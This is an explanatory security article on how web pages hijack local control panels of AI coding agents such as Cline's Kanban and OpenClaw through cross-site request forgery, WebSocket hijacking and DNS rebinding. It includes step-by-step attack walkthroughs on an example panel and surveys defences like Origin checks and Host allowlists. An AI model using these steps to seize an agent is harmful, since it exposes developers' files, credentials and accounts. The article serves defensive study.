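# Browser attacks on local control panels for AI agents: cross-site request forgery, DNS rebinding and WebSocket hijacking

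## How a web page can reach a program on the same computer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by editing files, running commands and calling online services. Many developers run agents on their own computers and direct them from a control panel, which is a web page served by a small web server on the same machine. The page shows what the agent is doing and lets the developer give it instructions. The server should accept requests only from that computer, but another web page open in the developer's browser can often reach it too, and can then read the agent's work or give it commands.

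Three attacks use the browser to reach a program on the same computer. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a page on one site makes the browser send a request that changes something on another server. In cross-site WebSocket hijacking, the page opens a lasting two-way connection to the other server. In DNS rebinding, the attacker points a host name first at their own server and then at the victim's machine, so the browser treats both as one site. All three attacks depend on how browsers keep sites apart and on how little a local server can learn about the sender of a request.

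### The parts of a control panel

Cline, a widely used open-source coding assistant, has a control panel called Kanban. *Hijacking the Agent* (Layani, 2026) describes how it works. Starting Kanban launches a web server at 127.0.0.1:3484, and the developer opens that address in a browser to see a board of tasks. The server keeps track of the project, passes what the developer types to the agent's terminal and streams the output back to the page. The agent runs with the full privileges of the developer's account, so it can read any file the developer can and use the developer's SSH keys and cloud credentials.

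OpenClaw, a personal assistant that also connects to calendars and messaging apps, has a similar design. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes a server at 127.0.0.1:18789 that holds the chat sessions and configuration and relays commands to the user's other devices. Both papers come from Oasis Security, which sells tools for controlling what agents may access and so has an interest in making the danger look general, though the technical details are specific enough to be judged on their own.

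In the address 127.0.0.1:3484, the number after the colon is the port, which the operating system uses to decide which program gets an incoming connection. 127.0.0.1, usually also reachable as "localhost", is a loopback address, which means it leads back to the same computer. MDN's *Local network access*, a page from Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, distinguishes loopback addresses from local ones such as 192.168.0.1, which work only within one network, and from public ones, which work from anywhere on the internet. A server that binds to 127.0.0.1 receives connections only from programs on its own machine, not from other computers on the office network or the internet.

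That protection is real, and many developers add no other. The Kanban server that Layani examined (version 0.1.59) required no password, token or other credential on any of its WebSocket connections. Layani attributes this to the assumption that if only the local machine can connect, whatever connects must be the panel's own page. Leaving out the login also saves users from having to choose a password, or copy a secret from a terminal into a browser, to use a program they have just started. OpenClaw did have a login, but it relied on the same assumption, since it approved new devices without asking the user when they connected from a loopback address.

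### Why the loopback address does not keep the browser out

A browser runs on the developer's computer, and so do the scripts it downloads from distant sites. When one of these scripts requests something from 127.0.0.1, the connection starts and ends on the same machine. A firewall between the computer and the internet can't block the request, because the request never crosses it. Checking the address a connection comes from doesn't help the server either. OpenClaw's server used that address to decide whether a client was local, but as Luz points out, connections from a browser and from OpenClaw's own command-line tool both come from 127.0.0.1.

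The attacker needs to know the port, but agent tools ship with a default one. Browsers refuse to connect to some ports. WHATWG's *Fetch*, the standard for how browsers make requests, lists 83 of them, including port 22 for remote logins and port 25 for mail, but not 3484 or 18789.

Some browsers now ask the user before letting a website contact the local network or the user's own machine, a feature called Local Network Access. If the browser doesn't ask, or the user agrees, only the browser's older rules for keeping sites separate protect the panel from a hostile page.

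### An example panel

A fictional panel makes those rules easier to follow. It listens at 127.0.0.1:8700 and offers the following:

- `GET /status` returns the current task, the project folder and the agent's latest messages.
- `POST /run` gives the agent a new instruction.
- `/events` is a WebSocket that streams the agent's output to the page and carries the developer's replies back.

GET and POST are methods of HTTP, the protocol of the web. A browser uses GET to fetch something and POST to send data that may change something. The example panel has no login and doesn't check headers, which are the labelled lines before the body of a request or response.

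### What the browser permits between sites

Browsers tell sites apart by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme (`http` or `https`), host name and port. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines two origins as the same only if all three parts are identical. The example panel's page and its `/status` address share the origin `http://127.0.0.1:8700`. A second panel on port 8701 would have a different origin. The address `http://localhost:8700` also has a different origin, even though it usually leads to the same server.

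The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from reading responses that belong to another origin. Browsers generally still let the page send requests to that origin, according to Barth. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Same Origin Policy* explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, without which there would be no web.

Suppose the developer has the example panel running and opens a page at `https://attacker.example`. This is how far the page's script gets:

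| What the script tries | Does the request reach the panel? | Can the page read the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /status` | Yes | No |
| `POST /run`, with the body labelled as plain text | Yes | No |
| `POST /run`, with the body labelled as JSON | No, only the browser's request for permission does | No |
| WebSocket to `/events` | Yes | Yes, and it can also write |

The first three rows follow from Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), a set of response headers that let pages from other origins read a server's responses. The W3C released a first draft in 2006 and gave the revised version its present name in 2009, according to *Cross Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* (2025), a university textbook chapter. When the script requests `/status`, the browser sends the request and checks the panel's response for an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header. If the header contains the page's origin, or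 an asterisk for "any origin", the script gets the response; otherwise it gets an error. The example panel sends no CORS headers, so the script can't read anything about the agent. WHATWG gives the protection of private servers behind firewalls as one reason for requiring servers to opt in. A panel that sent the asterisk would lose that protection and let every site read its status.

Before sending some requests, the browser sends a preflight, a separate OPTIONS request that lists the method and any unusual headers of the request to come. If the server's response does not allow them, the browser never sends the real request. According to MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, a request skips the preflight only if its method is GET, HEAD or POST and the script adds no headers beyond a few harmless ones. `Content-Type`, the header that labels the format of the body, must be `application/x-www-form-urlencoded`,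 `multipart/form-data` or `text/plain`. WHATWG adds that servers should expect a few exceptions, in which browsers send other content types without a preflight.

JSON, a common text format for sending data to a server, is not among the three content types that a page can send without a preflight. If a page labels a `POST /run` as JSON, the browser sends a preflight first. The example panel returns none of the required headers, so the browser never sends the instruction. If the page labels the same body as plain text, the browser sends it without a preflight, and a panel that reads the body without checking the label will pass the instruction to the agent. This makes cross-site request forgery possible. The page cannot see the reply, but the attacker may not need it.

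The gap is deliberate. HTML forms could send such requests to any origin before scripts could, and MDN explains that anyone who writes a server must therefore already be guarding against request forgery. That assumption may be reasonable for a bank, but it is unlikely to hold for a panel whose author believed that only the panel's own page could connect.

In many cases, the browser delivers a cross-origin request and withholds only the response from the page. Both Oasis papers overstate this protection. Layani says the browser sends a preflight whenever it detects a cross-origin request, and Luz says it blocks the request itself.

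### The WebSocket handshake

A WebSocket begins as an HTTP request and then becomes a lasting connection on which either side can send data at any time. For `/events`, the browser sends a GET request with the headers `Upgrade: websocket` and `Connection: Upgrade`, plus a `Sec-WebSocket-Key` header containing 16 random bytes written as text. The server appends a fixed string to that text, computes a SHA-1 hash of the result (a short fingerprint of the data) and returns the hash with the status code 101, "Switching Protocols". *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) includes this exchange so that an attacker cannot pass off an ordinary request, such as a form submission, as a WebSocket connection. The hash shows that the server has read a proper WebSocket request, but it does not identify who is connecting, because the browser performs the same handshake for any page that opens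 a WebSocket.

CORS does not apply to WebSocket connections. The browser sends no preflight before the handshake and does not check the response for `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`, so the server alone decides whether to accept the connection. If the panel returns status 101, the page at `attacker.example` can use `/events` as freely as the panel's own page does. Fette and Melnikov recommend that a server intended only for certain sites check the Origin header, which names the origin of the page that opened the connection, and refuse unexpected origins with status 403. They use the word "SHOULD", which in internet standards is weaker than a requirement. They also do not prescribe a login method, so a server can use cookies or any other method that works for HTTP.

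### The Host and Origin headers

When the developer types an instruction into the example panel's own page and submits it, the browser sends a request like this one, with routine headers left out:

```
POST /run HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8700
Origin: http://127.0.0.1:8700
Content-Type: application/json
```

The Host header contains the host name and port of the requested address. HTTP/1.1 requires every client to send this header and to copy its value from the address. Zhang (2017), in *RFC Errata*, quotes this rule from the 2014 text of the standard, and Reschke (2023) discusses it in the current text. The Origin header identifies the page that caused the request. Here the two headers agree, as they should when a page sends a request to the server it came from.

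If a script at `attacker.example` sent a POST to the same address, Host would be the same as above, because the destination is the same, but Origin would be `https://attacker.example`. For some requests, such as a form submitted from an `https` page to this `http` address, Origin would normally be `null`, so a panel that checks Origin has to refuse `null` too. In a DNS rebinding attack, Host contains the attacker's domain name.

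Origin is also missing from many requests. Under WHATWG's rules, the browser includes it in WebSocket handshakes, in cross-origin requests that use CORS, and in requests with any method other than GET or HEAD. When the panel's own page fetches `GET /status`, there is no Origin header, so a panel that refused every request without one would break its own page. But a missing header doesn't prove that a request came from the panel's page, because another site can tell the browser to load `/status` as an image, and that GET has no Origin either.

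Checks on these headers can work because the browser sets the headers itself. MDN's *Forbidden request header* lists Host and Origin among the headers that a page's script cannot set, together with every header whose name starts with `Sec-`. The script can choose the address it requests, which determines Host, but it cannot put a different address in the header. Other programs don't have this restriction, and Fette and Melnikov warn that a program connecting on its own behalf can send a fake Origin. A header check can therefore stop a web page in an ordinary browser, but it cannot establish which program sent a request.

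### The threat model

In these attacks, the attacker controls a page that the developer visits, and the developer only has to open it. The page may be on the attacker's own site, or on a respectable site that loads a script from a source the attacker has taken over, since an imported script runs with the full authority of the page that loads it. While the page stays open, the attacker can make the browser send requests to any address. The attacker can also run servers and register domain names, which DNS rebinding requires.

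The attacker has no malware on the developer's machine and no position on its network, so they cannot read a secret from a file on the disk, listen to local traffic or send requests with a forged Origin header. It is fair to judge defences against this attacker. Someone who can already run programs under the developer's account could get around an Origin check, but that does not mean the check has failed, because such a person can run shell commands without the panel. A shared computer is harder to protect. Every account on it can normally connect to the loopback address, so a program in another account could forge the headers and use privileges that its user lacks. Only a login or a secret token would keep that program out.

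### What an attacker gains

An ordinary development server shows a developer an unfinished website. A hostile page that reaches it might read source code or test data, or change records in a test database. The page could do much more if the server had a debugging console that ran code, so the difference between a development server and a control panel is one of degree. But a control panel is designed to turn messages into actions on the computer, so an attacker who can use it doesn't need to find another flaw.

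In Layani's account of Cline's Kanban, one connection immediately returned file paths, task descriptions, git history and the agent's chat messages, which might include credentials the developer had given the agent. It kept sending updates as the developer worked. Another connection put text into the agent's terminal as if the developer had typed it, and nothing distinguished that text from the developer's own input afterwards. By default, Cline also let the agent execute commands without asking for approval each time.

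Luz found that an attacker with administrator rights on OpenClaw's panel could read old conversations, send messages through the user's Slack or Telegram connections, and add scheduled jobs, which could keep running after the user closed the hostile page. The attacker could also send commands to the user's other connected devices, within the limits of each device's security policy. Requiring a person to approve each command might not limit the damage, because the attacker could use the same panel to change the approval rules on those devices.

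## Forged requests and hijacked WebSockets, 2001 to 2013

Peter Watkins named cross-site request forgery in 2001, in a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reported that it ranked among the twenty most exploited vulnerabilities of 2007. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) repeated a description of it as the "sleeping giant" of web flaws. Christian Schneider named the corresponding attack on WebSockets in 2013. Both attacks work on an AI agent's control panel much as they worked on the websites of their time, but they are easier if the panel has no login.

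### A forged request to the example panel

The developer has the example panel running at 127.0.0.1:8700 and opens a page at `https://attacker.example`. A script on that page sends a POST to `/run`, with an instruction for the agent in the body and `text/plain` as the label. Such a request needs no preflight, so the browser sends it at once, with these headers among others:

```
POST /run HTTP/1.1
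Host: 127.0.0.1:8700
Origin: https://attacker.example
Content-Type: text/plain
```

The panel reads the body, passes the instruction to the agent and replies that the task has started. The browser stops the script from reading that reply, but the agent is already working. Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* distinguishes CORS, which is about sharing responses, from CSRF, which is about accepting requests that change something.

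The attacker loses little by not seeing the reply. An agent can run commands and use the network, so the attacker can use the same instruction to make it send its results to a server they control.

The attacker doesn't need a script. A link or a redirect produces a GET and takes the whole tab to the panel's address. An image or an embedded frame produces a GET in the background. A form can produce a GET or a POST, and the POST can use any of the three content types that skip the preflight. The server's reply to a form normally replaces the page, which the developer would notice, but the attacker's page can direct the reply into an invisible frame. Barth and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on Google's login form.

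### Why a GET that changes something is worst

Suppose the panel's author also lets `/run` accept an instruction in the address of a GET request, because that is easy to test from the browser's address bar. HTTP requires GET requests to have no side effects, but Barth and colleagues note that some sites ignore the rule. An attacker can then fit the whole attack into the address of an image. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of an image tag whose address requests a bank transfer, so the bank moves the money when the browser tries to load the image.

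This means more people could carry out an attack. Barth and colleagues describe a "forum poster", who has no website and can't run scripts on anyone else's, but can post an image on a forum that the victim reads. A forum poster can trigger only GET requests, so they can't control a panel that accepts instructions only by POST.

A GET also bypasses several defences that stop a POST. The browser sends no Origin header with an ordinary image request, and some cookie rules and server libraries treat every GET as harmless. A panel can be vulnerable even if its author never wrote a GET route that changes state, because, as MDN warns, some web frameworks will handle a GET as a POST if the request specifies it.

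### Attacks with and without a login cookie

In the classic form of CSRF, the attacker uses the victim's login. When a user logs in, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of text that the browser sends with later requests so that the site can recognise the user. Browsers traditionally attached cookies according to a request's destination, regardless of which page had caused it, so a forged request to a bank arrived with the victim's own cookie. Barth and colleagues describe a 2007 Gmail flaw that let a hostile page add a filter to a visitor's account and forward the visitor's mail to the attacker. They report that an attacker used it to take over a domain name belonging to David Airey, though a footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the incident.

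The example panel has no login and sets no cookie. The attacker instead uses the browser's position on the network, which Barth and colleagues list alongside cookies as something a hostile page can exploit. This local form of the attack requires only that the panel is running, so the forged request works just as well if the developer logs out of everything, clears all cookies or uses a private window.

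A panel that doesn't use cookies can still be vulnerable to CSRF, but a developer might miss this by following the usual advice too literally, because most of it is about attacks that use cookies. MDN lists reliance on cookies alone among the conditions that make an attack possible. Valsorda includes network position in his definition, but leaves that case to a footnote and to browser restrictions. The distinction affects the choice of defence, because a measure that only keeps cookies out of forged requests doesn't protect a panel that works without them.

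### Hijacking a WebSocket

*Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* (Schneider, 2013) describes a WebSocket version of cross-site request forgery that Schneider found while testing applications for clients. Its example is an imaginary stock-trading site that sends prices to logged-in users and receives their orders over a WebSocket. If a logged-in user opens a hostile page, the page can start a WebSocket connection to the trading server. The browser attaches the user's cookie to the handshake, the server recognises the user and accepts the connection, and the attacker can then watch the portfolio and place orders.

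On the example panel the attack needs no cookie. A script at `attacker.example` opens a WebSocket to `/events`, and the browser sends a handshake that includes these lines:

```
GET /events HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8700
Origin: https://attacker.example
Connection: Upgrade
Upgrade: websocket
```

Because the WebSocket handshake involves no preflight or CORS check, the script can read and write on the connection as soon as the panel replies with status 101. Schneider observed that this reverses the usual default. If a server has no CORS support, the browser blocks pages from other origins from reading its responses to ordinary requests, but it lets them connect to a WebSocket server that has no protection against hijacking. The handshake request includes the attacker's origin, but only the server can check it and refuse the connection.

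Schneider called ordinary CSRF "write-only" and gave his attack a separate name because it also lets the attacker read. Reading gives someone attacking an agent a large advantage. If `/run` required the number of an open task, the sender of a forged POST would have to guess it, while a page connected to `/events` could wait for the number to appear. Since `/events` carries the developer's replies as well as the agent's output, the attacker could also see the agent ask for approval to run a command and then send that approval.

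### What RFC 6455 asks of servers

The WebSocket standard, RFC 6455, had addressed this in December 2011, twenty months before Schneider's article. Section 10.2 recommends that servers meant only for certain sites check the Origin header and refuse other pages with status 403. A control panel is such a server, because only its own page should connect to it.

Fette and Melnikov assume that the user trusts the browser but that a stranger may have written the script running in it. The browser reports the script's origin, and the server decides whether to give that script the same access as the browser. The check is meant to stop a malicious script from faking a handshake, not to keep out programs other than browsers.

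Many developers never added the Origin check. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, now lists missing Origin validation in WebSockets and notes that it makes CSRF attacks more powerful. Layani cited this entry in 2026 in connection with Cline's Kanban. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, tells testers to look for the same omission. Y-Security's *Testing WebSockets* (2024), a copy of OWASP's advice, states that the server is responsible for verifying Origin.

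### Checking the Origin header

The same check protects ordinary requests. Barth and colleagues proposed the Origin header for this purpose in 2008, to replace Referer, an older header that contains the address of the page a request came from. Referer may reveal a user's search terms or the name of an internal company page, so people and organisations had reasons to remove it. Origin contains only the scheme, host name and port. Adding it to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, took eight lines of code, but according to Valsorda some browsers did not send it with POST requests until 2020.

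To make this check, the example panel compares the header with two allowed origins, `http://127.0.0.1:8700` and `http://localhost:8700`. Valsorda recommends storing complete origins and testing for simple equality. A panel that accepted anything beginning with `http://localhost` would also accept `http://localhost.attacker.example`, which the owner of `attacker.example` can create. Schneider advised testers to try this kind of look-alike domain whenever they found an Origin check. A comparison that ignored the port would admit pages from every other server on the same machine. The panel also has to refuse `null`.

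A large website's own origin can be hard to determine because requests often pass through other servers that change the host name. Some servers therefore compare Origin with the request's Host header instead of keeping a list. A local panel's address and port are known, so it doesn't need this shortcut. The shortcut also fails in a DNS rebinding attack, because both headers contain the attacker's domain name and therefore match. Barth and colleagues advised servers that rely on network position to check Host as well.

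### When the Origin header is missing

A server must decide how to treat a request that has no Origin header, and the history of the Referer header shows why that choice matters. Facebook's login form once checked Referer but accepted requests that lacked it. Barth and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could bypass this check by sending the visitor through a page with an `ftp` address and submitting the form from there, because no major browser sent a Referer from such pages.

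Refusing requests without a Referer header also blocks legitimate users, and in April 2008 the same researchers measured how many. They spent $200 on advertisements that made visitors' browsers send test requests to their servers, and collected results from 283,945 ad displays. The header was missing for roughly 3 to 11 percent of users over unencrypted HTTP, but only 0.05 to 0.22 percent over HTTPS. Network equipment can remove a header from HTTP traffic but usually can't alter HTTPS, so the network was probably removing it more often than the browser was. A site on plain HTTP would therefore have turned away too many users by refusing these requests. A local control panel also uses plain HTTP, but its traffic doesn't normally leave the computer, so network equipment can't remove the header.

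Origin is harder for an attacker to suppress. A browser that hides the origin of a POST sends `null` instead of leaving the header out, so a POST without the header should come from an old browser or from a program that isn't a browser. Valsorda would therefore accept a request that has neither Origin nor the newer Sec-Fetch-Site header. Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, another copy of an OWASP guide, is stricter and recommends blocking a request that has neither Origin nor Referer.

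Valsorda's rule suits a general-purpose library, which would otherwise break many scripts and command-line tools. He does mention that it could fail because some privacy extensions delete Origin. For a panel that can start commands, the stricter rule seems better. The panel's own page always sends Origin with a POST and with a WebSocket handshake, so the rule blocks only other programs, which should identify themselves with a secret anyway. The rule can't extend to every GET, because the panel's own page sends no Origin when it fetches `/status`.

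### The Sec-Fetch-Site header

Browsers now send another header that covers those GET requests. Sec-Fetch-Site comes from a specification that, according to Lock, in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers*, first appeared in 2019, and all major browsers have supported it since March 2023. The browser compares the origin of the page with the destination of the request and reports the result as one of four values:

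- `same-origin` means that scheme, host name and port all match.
- `same-site` means that the two belong to the same site but differ in origin.
- `cross-site` means that they belong to different sites.
- `none` means that the user started the request directly, for instance from a bookmark.

The Sec-Fetch-Site header is `same-origin` when the panel's own page fetches `/status` and `cross-site` when a page at `attacker.example` loads the same address as an image. The panel can therefore tell the two requests apart, although neither has an Origin header. Browsers send Sec-Fetch-Site only to destinations they consider trustworthy, which generally means HTTPS but also includes loopback addresses. A Firefox security engineer confirmed to Willison, a software developer, that this applies to localhost.

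Valsorda did his research for the Go programming language, whose standard library has offered a ready-made check since version 1.25. It works in this order:

1. Allow every GET, HEAD and OPTIONS request.
2. Allow the request if its Origin is on a list of trusted origins.
3. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, allow `same-origin` and `none`, and refuse everything else.
4. If both Sec-Fetch-Site and Origin are missing, allow the request.
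5. Otherwise, allow the request only if the host and port in Origin match the Host header.

This check would stop the forged POST to `/run` at the third step. It would not protect `/events`, because a WebSocket handshake is a GET and passes at the first step. An image could also still trigger a GET that changes something. A panel that relied on this check would still have to verify Origin on every WebSocket handshake and keep commands out of GET requests.

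The value `same-site` needs particular care on a developer's machine. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* defines a site as a scheme and a registrable domain such as `example.com`, regardless of port. The code in *domains.rs*, from the experimental browser engine Servo, also ignores the port and compares only scheme and host. `http://localhost:8700` and `http://localhost:3000` are therefore the same site, although they may belong to unrelated programs. `http://127.0.0.1:8700` is a different site from both because its host name is different.

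MDN's sample code for Sec-Fetch-Site accepts both `same-origin` and `same-site`. That may be reasonable for a company that controls all its subdomains, but on a control panel it would admit requests from any web page served under the same local host name. Browsers have not always agreed on the label for such requests. In *Sec-Fetch-Site inconsistent on localhost/IPs*, a Firefox 92 user, jannis, reported that the browser labeled a request from one localhost port to another `cross-site`, but labeled a request between two ports on an ordinary domain `same-site`. A panel that accepts only `same-origin` for requests from web pages rejects these cross-port requests under either label.

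### Requiring JSON or a custom header

A panel can also use the preflight as a defense. If `/run` accepts only bodies labeled `application/json`, a foreign page can't avoid the preflight, and its instruction never arrives. Requiring a custom header, with any value, has the same effect.

In 2008 Barth and colleagues objected that this forced a site to send every change by script, which ruled out ordinary forms. A control panel's page usually works by script already, so it loses very little. But the panel has to enforce the label, because many servers built for JSON will also read a body marked `text/plain`. Y-Security warns that such servers remain open to forgery even if their own pages always send the right type.

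The defence also depends on the panel's CORS settings. Developers sometimes configure a local server to approve preflights from any origin, often to make some other tool work, and the server then approves those from hostile pages too. Even with strict settings, the defence does not protect WebSockets or GET requests that carry no unusual headers.

### Anti-forgery tokens

Before browsers offered reliable headers, most sites defended themselves with an anti-forgery token. The server puts a long random value in its own page, the page sends the value back with every request that changes something, and the server rejects any such request without it. A page from another site can send a request but can't read the panel's page to get the value. As Valsorda points out, this defence depends on the token not leaking.

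Tokens often leaked. Barth and colleagues examined NoForge, a tool that added tokens to a site's pages automatically. It attached the token to every link, including links to other websites, so those sites received a copy. It also failed to add tokens to forms that scripts built in the browser. OWASP advises against putting tokens in URLs because URLs end up in browser histories and log files.

Sites usually tie the token to a user's login session. A panel without a login could instead create one random token each time it starts, write it into its page and have the page's script return it in a custom header. For the WebSocket, Schneider recommended either a token in the handshake or a separate authentication step inside the connection. The second suits a local panel better because the script can send the token as the first message. A token in the handshake would normally have to go in the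 URL, since browser scripts can't add their own headers to a WebSocket handshake.

Any program on the machine can request the panel's page and read an anti-forgery token of this kind from it, so the token cannot serve as a password. A token that must also keep out other programs has to reach the developer's browser some way other than through that page.

### SameSite cookies and the port problem

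If a panel has a login cookie, it can use the cookie's SameSite setting to have the browser withhold it from requests that start on other sites. With `Strict`, the browser withholds the cookie from all such requests, while with `Lax` it still sends the cookie when the user navigates to the panel by a GET request, such as by following a link. A hostile page can trigger that navigation itself, so `Lax` doesn't protect a GET request that changes something.

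Developers should set a cookie's `SameSite` value explicitly. Chrome began treating cookies without one as `Lax` in 2020, and OWASP's guide reports that Firefox and Edge followed. But Valsorda writes that the change mostly failed because it broke too many login systems, and that the resulting browser defaults, some of which exempt recently set cookies or allow POST requests, are not effective protection.

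SameSite would have prevented the attack on Schneider's trading site, because a handshake started by a foreign page would arrive without the user's cookie. It protects a panel on a developer's computer less well than an ordinary website, because browsers ignore the port when deciding whether two pages belong to the same site. A page from `http://localhost:3000` therefore counts as the same site as a panel at `http://localhost:8700`, and the browser attaches even a `Strict` cookie to the page's requests. Developers often run several local servers, and one of them might serve an unfinished website that includes third-party scripts or displays text from the internet without sanitizing it. An attacker who gets a script into such a page can send requests to the panel with the developer's cookie attached.

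The browser can also send the cookie to the wrong server. A bug report to Mozilla describes how an ordinary cookie set by one localhost port was sent with requests to another. The program on port 3000 may therefore receive the panel's login cookie whenever the developer opens the program's page, and could use it to contact the panel directly, without a browser and with any Origin header. Denicola (2019), in *PSA*, announced the addition of a scheme to the HTML standard's definition of a site, but this doesn't help when both servers use plain HTTP. An exact Origin check stops a hostile page on port 3000, because an origin includes the port, but it can't stop a program that has obtained the cookie.

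## DNS rebinding and the Host allowlist, 1996 to 2024

The same-origin policy protects the panel only while the browser treats the hostile page and the panel as different origins. DNS rebinding defeats this protection by pointing the attacker's host name at the developer's computer. Browsers identify an origin by its host name, not its IP address, so the page and the panel then share an origin.

### Rebinding the example panel

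The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. The owner of a domain decides which DNS server answers for it, so the owner of `attacker.example` can return any address, including 127.0.0.1. Each answer has a time-to-live, the number of seconds a computer may reuse it before asking again.

Against the example panel at 127.0.0.1:8700, the attack goes like this:

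1. The developer opens a page that loads `http://attacker.example:8700/`, perhaps in an invisible frame. The attacker's DNS server returns the address of the attacker's web server, with a very short time-to-live.
2. The browser connects to that web server on port 8700 and receives a page containing a script. The page's origin is `http://attacker.example:8700`.
3. The attacker's DNS server changes its answer to 127.0.0.1.
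4. After the first answer has expired, the script requests `/status` from its own origin. The browser looks the name up again, gets 127.0.0.1 and connects to port 8700 on the developer's computer, where the panel is listening.
5. The panel returns the current task, the project folder and the agent's latest messages. Scheme, host name and port all match those of the page, so the browser gives the response to the script, which can send it on to another of the attacker's servers.

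The attacker has to serve the page from port 8700 because the port is part of the origin (GitHub, *DNS rebinding attacks explained*). They don't have to break into anyone's DNS server. DNSSEC, which puts digital signatures on DNS answers, doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker owns the domain and can sign both answers (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, 2009).

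If the script next sends the agent an instruction, the panel receives a request with these headers among others:

```
POST /run HTTP/1.1
Host: attacker.example:8700
Origin: http://attacker.example:8700
Content-Type: application/json
```

The script can label the body as JSON and add a custom header because a same-origin request needs no preflight. An anti-forgery token doesn't help if the panel writes it into its own page, since the script can fetch the page, read the token and send it back.

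Rebinding does not give the attacker the developer's cookies. The browser stores a cookie under the host name that set it, so it won't attach a login cookie for `127.0.0.1` to a request for `attacker.example`, even when both hosts lead to the panel. GitHub therefore recommends a strong login for local servers too.

A login protects only the routes that require it, though. Deluge, a file-sharing program with a web interface, required no login on the route that served the interface's scripts, and a flaw in that route let a caller read other files on the disk. GitHub explained how a rebinding page could have used the flaw to fetch Deluge's settings, including a hash of the administrator's password that an attacker could then try to crack. Deluge's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.2.0.

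HTTPS also stops the attack. Over HTTPS, the browser would require a certificate for `attacker.example` from whichever server it reached, and the panel couldn't supply one. The example panel uses plain HTTP, so the browser never checks whether the server at the new address belongs to the domain's owner.

### Which checks a rebound request passes

CORS does not apply to DNS rebinding, because the browser treats the attacker's page and the panel as the same origin. A panel that sends no CORS headers, normally the safest setting, is as exposed to rebinding as one that lets every site read its responses.

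Comparing Origin with Host also fails against DNS rebinding, because the two headers match. Checkmarx, a security company, lists this comparison as a protection against WebSocket hijacking in a guide to secure programming in Go. The comparison does stop a page that connects directly to 127.0.0.1.

Go's built-in protection against forged requests has the same gap. Browsers omit the Sec-Fetch-Site header from these requests because they don't treat a plain HTTP address at `attacker.example` as trustworthy, even if it resolves to the browser's own machine. Without that header, the Go check compares Origin with Host and accepts the POST because they match.

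A later example comes from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents that includes a local web server. *ADK Origin Check Middleware* describes a check that Google added in version 1.27.3. The check lets all GET requests through and accepts POST, PUT and DELETE requests if the Origin header is on an allowlist, matches the Host header, or is missing.

petrmarinec, in *Reject non-loopback Host headers for loopback web servers*, sent this server a request in which Host and Origin both named `rebind.attacker.example:8000`, and the server accepted it. After petrmarinec added a check on Host, the server refused the same request with status 403. This was a test of the server's decision, using a test client instead of a browser, but the headers were those that a browser would send after rebinding.

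A server that accepts requests with no Origin header leaves another gap. The rebound page's request for `/status` has no Origin header, like one from the panel's own page, so the server accepts it and the script can read the response. pkg.go.dev's *gorilla* (2024) documents a Go function that approves a request if Origin is missing or equal to Host, so it would approve every request in the attack above.

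A fixed list of allowed origins blocks the rebound `POST /run` and the WebSocket handshake to `/events`, because both carry the origin `http://attacker.example:8700`, which isn't on the list. But the panel still has to accept `GET /status` requests without an Origin header, so an attacker could read the agent's messages there.

### The Host allowlist

Every rebound request, including a GET without an Origin header, contains the attacker's domain name in its Host header. The script could request `127.0.0.1:8700` instead to send the right Host header, but then the request would be cross-origin again and the browser would withhold the response.

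A Host allowlist relies on this. The example panel would answer only requests whose Host is `127.0.0.1:8700` or `localhost:8700`, and would refuse requests with no Host. It should check Host first, on every route. If it skipped the check on the main page, an attacker could still read an anti-forgery token from that page. As with Origin, it should compare the whole value, since an attacker can also rebind a look-alike such as `localhost.attacker.example`.

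Jackson and colleagues recommended checking the Host header on any server that grants access based on the browser's network position. They noted that some servers, such as the one behind a home router's settings page, have no configured hostname to check against, and that old versions of Flash and Java let a page forge the header. Neither limit is much of an obstacle for a local panel today, since its address is fixed and browsers no longer run those plug-ins. A developer who reaches the panel through a tunnel or a container may have to add another name to the allowlist.

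The allowlist does nothing against cross-site request forgery or WebSocket hijacking aimed directly at 127.0.0.1, because those requests carry the correct Host. The table compares three checks, assuming that both Origin checks accept a GET without the header:

| Request from the hostile page | Origin must equal Host | Origin must be on a fixed list | Host must be on a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
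| `POST /run` sent to 127.0.0.1 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| WebSocket to 127.0.0.1 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| `POST /run` after rebinding | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| WebSocket after rebinding | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| `GET /status` after rebinding | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

A panel without a login therefore needs both a Host allowlist and an Origin check. Neither stops an image request sent directly to 127.0.0.1, so the panel must also not run commands in response to GET requests.

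### Java applets, 1996

The idea behind DNS rebinding is almost as old as browser scripts. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) described it as a flaw in how browsers handled Java applets, small programs that a web page could download and run on the visitor's computer.

A Java applet was allowed to connect only to the server it came from. To enforce this, Java looked up all the addresses of that server and all the addresses of the host name the applet requested. It allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But the applet could request a name in the attacker's domain, for which the attacker's DNS server supplied the addresses. That server could return two addresses, one for the attacker's own machine and one for the target. Because the first address was on both lists, Java allowed the connection, and the applet connected to the target.

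Dean and colleagues considered this especially dangerous for a browser behind a firewall, because the applet could attack any machine inside it. They demonstrated the attack with an applet that used an old vulnerability in the sendmail mail server to run commands on the machine it reached. Steve Gibbons had independently thought of the same attack.

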